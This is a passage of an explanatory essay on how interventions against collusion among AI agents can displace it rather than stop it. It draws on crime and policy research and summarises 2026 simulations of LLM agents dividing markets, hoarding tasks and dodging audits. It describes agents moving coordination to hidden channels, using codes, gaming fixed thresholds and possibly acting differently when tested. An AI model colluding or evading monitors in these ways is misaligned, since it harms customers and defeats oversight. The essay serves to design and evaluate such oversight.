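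The real results were less extreme. After eight months, unemployed people who had been offered help were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains did not last and came partly by reducing the job prospects of eligible job seekers who received no help. This displacement was stronger where jobs were scarce and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

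A company that runs many separate groups of AI agents could introduce audits in the same way, auditing no agents in some groups, a quarter in others, and so on. If unaudited agents colluded more in groups where most of the others were audited, collusion would be moving to them. If they colluded less, the benefits of the audits would be spreading to them, perhaps because their usual partners had stopped colluding.

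This design works only if the groups are separate. Agents in different groups may share a memory or a library of files, or have the same owner, who can move business from an audited group to an unaudited one. The company would have to assign all the connected groups to the same proportion, which leaves fewer independent groups to compare and makes the estimates less precise. The design also doesn't show whether collusion has moved outside the company's systems.

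### Measuring outcomes as well as messages

Police have a rough idea of where displaced crime might go, but an operator that closes a channel between AI agents may not know where their coordination will move. The agents may not even need another channel to coordinate. The operator can still measure the effects of coordination without knowing where or how it happens.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
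|---|---|---|
| Messages | Agreements and attempts to reach them | Codes, unmonitored channels and tacit coordination |
| Prices | Whether customers still pay too much | Agreements to reduce quality or divide up customers, if prices stay the same |
| Correlated choices | Whether agents act alike more often than expected | The reason, which may be a shared model or shared news |
| Losses to outsiders | Harm from coordination through any channel | Victims who do not appear in the records, and who caused the loss |

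Messages can also raise false alarms. In the COLOSSEUM experiments, agents with a private channel talked more about colluding but gained no clear advantage. An operator should measure how much outsiders lose separately from overall performance, because overall performance hardly changed in those experiments when a coalition enriched itself.

To judge whether an intervention reduced collusion, an authority has to compare prices with a benchmark, such as costs. If a seller's price falls from $12 to $11 after an intervention while the cost of the product falls from $8 to $6, the markup rises from 50% to 83%, and collusion may have become worse even though the price fell. Where costs are unknown, the authority can compare prices with those in a similar market, provided that the collusion has not moved there.

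Correlated choices also need a benchmark. Suppose two sellers each offer a discount on 30% of days. If they decided independently, their discounts would coincide on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of days. If they actually coincide on 24%, the sellers might be coordinating, or they might run the same model and respond to the same costs. To separate these explanations, the operator could run copies of the two models that face the same costs but cannot observe or contact each other. If the copies' discounts coincide on 20% of days, coordination between the sellers might explain only the remaining four percentage points. Matching that comes from similarity alone can also harm customers, so the operator should report both the 24% overlap and the four-point excess. A very low overlap can be suspicious too, because members of a bidding ring may take turns to win.

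### Counting controllers and following agents

A rule that rewards many participants can produce more accounts without producing more owners. Suppose a market has 50 accounts, each with 2% of the trade. On the measure of concentration used for Ethereum's builders, the market scores 0.02, which suggests strong competition. But if one company controls 30 of the accounts, it has 60% of the trade, and grouping the accounts by controller raises the score to about 0.37.

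The operator will often be unsure which accounts have the same owner, because a common source of funds, as among the ERC-8004 reviewers, doesn't prove common ownership. It is therefore better to calculate the score twice, once treating all suspected links as real and once counting only confirmed ones. If the intervention looks successful only in the second calculation, the evidence that it worked is weak. Even a correct count of owners won't show whether they have secret agreements with each other or whether their agents run on the same model.

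Counting the accounts or controllers in one system also does not show which ones have moved to another. The study of Parler's closure avoided this problem by following people's browsing across other platforms. Several operators could follow agents in a similar way by sharing a permanent identifier for each one. This would miss agents that return under a new identity or move to a system outside the arrangement. Agents whose owners agree to tracking may also be the least likely to collude. Other agents can take up the practice after the original ones stop, so the operators would need to measure activity in the places where agents meet as well as follow individual agents.

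Colluding sellers have reason to hide where they have gone, so it may be easier to measure displacement through their customers, who have no reason to hide what they pay. Suppose a sample of business customers share all their purchase records, and their overpayments fall by $60,000 a month in the marketplace under audit but by only $25,000 across all marketplaces. Their overpayments in other marketplaces have then risen by $35,000 a month, which the authority can work out without knowing how the sellers are coordinating. Some of that rise could have another cause, so the authority would still need a comparison with customers whom the audits could not have affected. The sample would also miss displacement onto new victims.

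### How long to watch

Displacement can take time, because agents have to find an alternative and persuade others to join them. Guerette advises measuring several times after an intervention and notes that most evaluations of crime prevention stop within two years. An early measurement can overstate or understate an intervention's lasting effect. Sandwich attacks on Solana fell sharply when Jito closed its queue but then rose again, and the French job seekers' gains at eight months did not last. In Cahill's study, however, the reduction in crime in Milwaukee grew stronger later in the study.

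The authority should state in advance when it will measure and which result will count as success. Otherwise it can stop measuring as soon as it sees a good month. For example, if the intervention has no effect but random variation gives each month a 10% chance of looking like a clear improvement, an authority that checks monthly for a year and stops at the first such result would have about a 72% chance of announcing a success.

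For AI agents, the number of interactions may matter more than the number of days. In the *Sticky Collusion* experiments, collusion often re-formed within five episodes of an agent's replacement, and busy agents could complete five episodes in minutes. Moving to another platform may depend on human owners and take months. A sensible plan would include frequent measurements at first and another at a fixed later date. Measurement should also continue after a temporary intervention ends. In the UK, periodic auctions kept a larger share of trading after dark pools reopened, and data ending on the last day of the ban would not have shown this.

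## Testing an intervention before it is used

Trading records showed where hidden orders moved in response to Europe's cap, but only after they had moved. An authority that wants to know this in advance could project from agents' past behaviour, but the projection may fail because the intervention changes the reasons for that behaviour.

### Why past behaviour can mislead

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies because they treated people's habits, such as how much of their income they spend, as fixed. Lucas argued that these habits come from decisions based partly on what people expect to happen. A new policy changes what they expect, so it can also change the habits.

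Consumer spending is one of Lucas's examples. People spend more of an increase in income if they expect it to last. Suppose most past increases were permanent and people spent 90 cents of every extra dollar. A government that sends everyone a one-off payment can't assume people will spend the same share, because they know it won't be repeated. Lucas added that a model can forecast well in the short term and still be useless for comparing policies. People usually adapt slowly, so a short-term forecast can be accurate without predicting how they will adapt.

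The same mistake is easy to make in the two-channel model from the first section, where the watched channel costs 2 and the hidden one costs 5. Suppose the authority raises the cost of the watched channel to 4 and sees the number of coordinators fall from 80 to 60. Ten agents have stopped for each unit of added cost, so the authority predicts that a cost of 8 would leave only 20. But 50 would remain, all on the hidden channel. The authority's data were accurate, but it collected them when no agent had a reason to use that channel.

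Economists responded by simulating people whose expectations change with the policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposes a way to do this with existing models and applies it to two models of the US economy.

### Whether agents know about the change

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, distinguish two kinds of intervention. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Agents know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention comes after they have chosen, and they keep the same policies. The difference depends on what the agents know when they choose, so a secret change to the rules of the game is post-policy while it stays secret.

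Suppose the authority in the two-channel model adds a fee of 6 to channel 1, which raises its cost from 2 to 8. The table shows what the authority would find in three tests.

| Test | On channel 1 | On channel 2 | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 80 | 0 | – |
| Agents don't know about the fee | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents know, but the test leaves out channel 2 | 20 | – | 60 |
| Agents know, and both channels are open | 0 | 50 | 30 |

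If the agents don't know about the fee, all 80 continue, although 60 of them now lose money. An authority that ran only this test might conclude that fees don't work. Leaving out channel 2 is an easier mistake to make, because the agents do respond to the fee and it appears to stop 60 of them. If the test included channel 2, 30 of those 60 would move there instead of stopping, and so would the 20 that stay.

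*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions. If a random half of the 80 coordinators hear about the fee, about 15 will stop and 25 will move. The other 40 will stay on channel 1 until they notice the fee.

There may also be more than one correct prediction of an intervention's effect. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated system decides whether to hire them. The game has several equilibria, which give the worker an expected payoff of 5, 4 or 3.5. If someone forces the worker to attend and the firm doesn't know, the payoff is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the two had reached. If the firm knows that a lottery decides who attends, it can no longer infer anything about the worker from a degree, so it always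 offers the job and the payoff is 4.25. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer such questions with a set of values or with bounds.

Channel 2 can similarly produce two outcomes, because an agent that moves there alone has nobody to coordinate with. If each agent waits for the others, 20 stay on channel 1 and 60 stop, as in the test without channel 2. If they move together, 50 end up on channel 2.

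### Predicting where drug traffic would go

Sometimes the alternatives are easy to list. For example, traffickers who drive drugs across Mexico to the United States have to use roads, and those roads are mapped.

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied the effects of Mexico's crackdowns on trafficking. Governments tend to send forces where violence is already changing, so simply comparing places with and without crackdowns would be misleading. Dell instead compared places where the conservative PAN party narrowly won mayoral elections with places where it narrowly lost. The PAN led the campaign against trafficking, so its victory could bring a tougher approach. Such close results are largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of places should otherwise be similar. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

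Researchers can check how similar the places were. An online analysis of such elections, *Does cracking down on drug trafficking organization inadvertently cause violence to increase?*, compares 72 municipalities that the PAN won with 80 that it lost. The two groups had similar road networks, and their average distances from the United States differed by no more than 30 kilometres. The analysis also looks for differences in violence before the new mayors took office, because the mayors could not have caused those differences.

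Dell found that drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories. The evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled an area, and that rivals then fought to take it over.

To predict where the drugs would go, Dell represented the roads as a network connecting the places that produce drugs to the United States. In the simplest version, traffickers take the shortest route, and a narrow PAN victory in a municipality closes the roads through it. Suppose the shortest route is 900 kilometres long and passes through town A, the next is 960 kilometres and passes through B, and a third is 1,100 kilometres and passes through C. If the PAN wins in A, the model predicts traffic will move to B. If it wins in both A and B, traffic will move to C. The prediction requires only a map, the places of production and the election results, so an authority could make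 it before a crackdown begins.

Dell checked the predicted routes against drug seizures. If traffic has moved to a predicted route, police there should find more drugs, although seizures also depend on how hard they look. Dell concludes that PAN victories did divert traffic and that violence increased along the alternative routes. The crackdowns therefore seem to have increased violence both at the target and elsewhere. The study measures the effect of a PAN mayor, which could include more than crackdowns, and the result may not apply where one party wins easily.

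No map shows all the ways AI agents can coordinate, so whoever designs a test has to decide which alternatives to include. Two simulations from 2026 illustrate how much this choice matters.

### Fines and written rules in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced penalties prevent collusion better than written rules. Two language-model agents ran rival firms. Each firm could make up to 100 units per round, split between two products. One firm could make the first product for $40 and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms chose only how much to produce, and each product's price fell as their combined output of it rose, a setup called Cournot competition. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm made only the product it could make for less.

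Some pairs of firms had no rules about collusion. Others read a notice that prohibited it and said their decisions might be monitored. In a third version, a program monitored their output and market shares for signs of collusion. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could reduce their penalties by changing their behaviour.

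The researchers ran each version 90 times, using three models in six pairings, and scored collusion from 0 to 4. The most severe level occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the notice and 6% with enforcement. The notice increased collusion between pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, raising their average score from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. If enforcement had no effect, all six averages would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

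The threat of penalties was not enough on its own. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that collusion stops paying when

pS ≥ the gain from colluding

where p is the chance that the program catches a firm and S is the cost of the penalties that follow. With the demand and costs of the earlier experiment that they set out to replicate, dividing the market perfectly raises a firm's profit from $1,444 to $1,800 per round, a gain of $356. If the program catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be at least $711. The first fine would be $630, which is slightly too low, and the second would be $1,350.

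The agents could not send messages, leave the market or sell anywhere else, and no new firm could enter. The experiment therefore could not show whether enforcement would move collusion to another channel or market.

The firms could still have changed how they colluded, and the score might not have detected the change. The score measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. The program used similar measures to select firms for penalties, and it sent firms notices to diversify. The table applies the score to four possible outcomes. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product.

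| Outcome | Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7, 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Perfect market division | 60, 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Division with high output | 80, 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| Both firms restrict output | 35, 25 | $70.00 | $1,550 | 0 |

The earlier experiment often produced splits of about 80 and 5. Such splits score as severe collusion, although customers pay less than they would under competition. If both firms instead make both products but hold back their output, customers pay the monopoly price and the score is zero. Another of the program's signals flags firms whose output stays too similar, so it might have caught this second case.

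The study does not report what customers paid. Total profits were lower with enforcement, but the fines, less collusion or both could explain this. The results are good evidence that enforced penalties stop firms from dividing products between them, but weaker evidence that the penalties protect customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds, and recommend further tests with more firms and communication between them.

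### Deposits that an informer can win

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tried to break up coalitions from within. Each agent pays an "honesty deposit" when it joins the system. If a member of a coalition reports the others before the coalition does any damage, the informer receives their deposits. With deposits of 1,000, an informer gains 4,000 by reporting a five-member coalition but only 1,000 by reporting a two-member one. To discourage false accusations, the scheme requires the informer to put up a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the report proves false.

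In the simulation, ten agents chose tasks from a shared pool, and some could collude by hoarding tasks or blocking others. Without an honesty deposit, every agent that could collude did. At the least random setting for the models' answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. At the most random setting, collusion nearly disappeared in every model only when deposits reached 3,000 to 4,000.

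These deposits were much smaller than the theory requires. To guarantee that informing always pays, the paper's formula sets the deposit at half the total profit from all tasks. For 1,000 tasks with a profit of 100 each, that would be 50,000. The formula is based on an extreme case in which the colluders take every task, so a smaller deposit might often be enough. But the models may have been more cautious than their payoffs justified, and more calculating agents might have continued to collude.

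In one variant, Liu and colleagues removed the reward for informing but kept the penalties. DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at deposits above 3,000 and reached 53% at 4,000, so a test that stopped at 3,000 would have missed the rebound. The researchers conclude that punishment alone can't reliably deter collusion. The rebound may have occurred because the second deposit grows with the first, which makes informing riskier when the informer has nothing to gain. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the rebound could be specific to DeepSeek.

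In separate runs, the system completed tasks at its normal rate once an agent had reported the coalition. The researchers had decided in advance that one agent would report it, so these runs don't show how often agents will report a coalition.

The agents had some freedom to negotiate. In a test with real robots and no deposits, a robot car offered to block one of two robot arms and invited both arms to bid for its help. When the researchers introduced deposits, the agents said they would not collude.

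However, the agents did not have the option of refusing to pay a deposit and working on another system instead. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective if agents have strong ways to coordinate outside the blockchain contracts that hold the deposits. For example, five colluders could each leave 5,000 with an outside party that keeps all the money if anyone informs. An informer would then gain 4,000 but lose 5,000. The method relies on anonymity to protect informers from retaliation, but this arrangement punishes every member, so nobody needs to know who informed. Anonymity also offers little protection in a two-member coalition, because the member who stayed silent can guess that the other one informed.

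### A procedure for testing

Suppose a marketplace suspects that AI sellers use messages to fix prices, and wants to charge them a fee for messaging each other. It could test the fee as follows.

1. List the ways in which sellers could coordinate without messages, such as shared files, the last digits of prices or a rival marketplace. Then pay a separate team to look for ways that are missing from the list.
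2. Tell the agents about the fee and give them time to adapt, once with these alternatives open and once with them closed. The difference between the results helps to show how much coordination the fee would move.
3. Start some runs with new agents and others with groups that already collude. The marketplace can resume saved histories, as Cahyono did in *Sticky Collusion*, so that the same group faces each version of the fee.
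4. Let sellers enter, leave and split into several accounts. If the fee applies only above a certain number of messages per account, splitting may be the cheapest way to avoid it.
5. Measure harm through something that the fee does not directly reward or punish, such as how much customers overpay.
6. Try fees well above and below the intended level, in case the effect reverses.
7. Choose the final version of the fee, then test it again in new runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used early runs to choose their penalties and reported results only from later ones.

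The marketplace also has to repeat the test often enough to catch occasional outcomes. If sellers move together to a hidden channel in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will miss it. With 30 runs, the chance falls to 4%. Even if 90 runs contain no such move, the true rate could be about 3%. Repeating the same starting conditions may not be enough, because agents can settle into the same equilibrium each time. The marketplace should also vary the models, the number of sellers and what sellers know about each other.

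An average can hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose a marketplace tests a fee in ten runs, and the net effect is 30 in nine of them and −70 in the tenth. The average of 20 looks like a success, but the marketplace could end up with the −70 if it introduces the fee everywhere. It should report the worst result as well as the average, and explain what led to that result.

### From simulation to gradual introduction

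A simulation can include only the alternatives its designers thought of, and it relies on their assumptions about how difficult or expensive each one is to use. It is therefore better at revealing a way for coordination to move than at ruling one out. It also can't show how human owners will respond, such as by building a new marketplace or changing their agents' instructions. The results may not apply to later models. Some models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, a risk Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also mention.

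For these reasons, the marketplace should introduce the fee in stages. It could begin with a tenth of its separate groups of sellers and use the field measures from the previous section to look for displacement. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends combining evidence from simulations, benchmarks, observation of real systems and deliberate attempts to make a system fail.

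A short trial raises a version of the problem Lucas described, because agents may respond differently to a fee they expect to end soon. Suppose an agent in the two-channel model must pay 30 once to set up channel 2. With the fee in place, moving there saves an agent at most 3 per round, so it takes at least ten rounds to recover the 30. In a five-round trial nobody would move, and the fee would appear to stop 60 of the 80 coordinators. If the fee became permanent, patient agents would set up channel 2. A small trial can instead exaggerate displacement, because sellers can move to groups that don't yet have to pay the fee.

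The marketplace should decide before the first stage which results would make it withdraw the fee. For example, it could withdraw the fee if customers' total overpayments across all marketplaces have not fallen by 10% within six months, or if honest sellers leave at twice the usual rate. Without such a rule, the managers who introduced the fee would have to judge their own decision, and they could always ask for more time.

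Withdrawing the fee may not reverse its effects. Once sellers have set up a hidden channel, they can keep using it, just as some investors continued to use periodic auctions after Europe's dark pools reopened. The first stage should therefore be small enough for the marketplace to accept its effects even if they are permanent.
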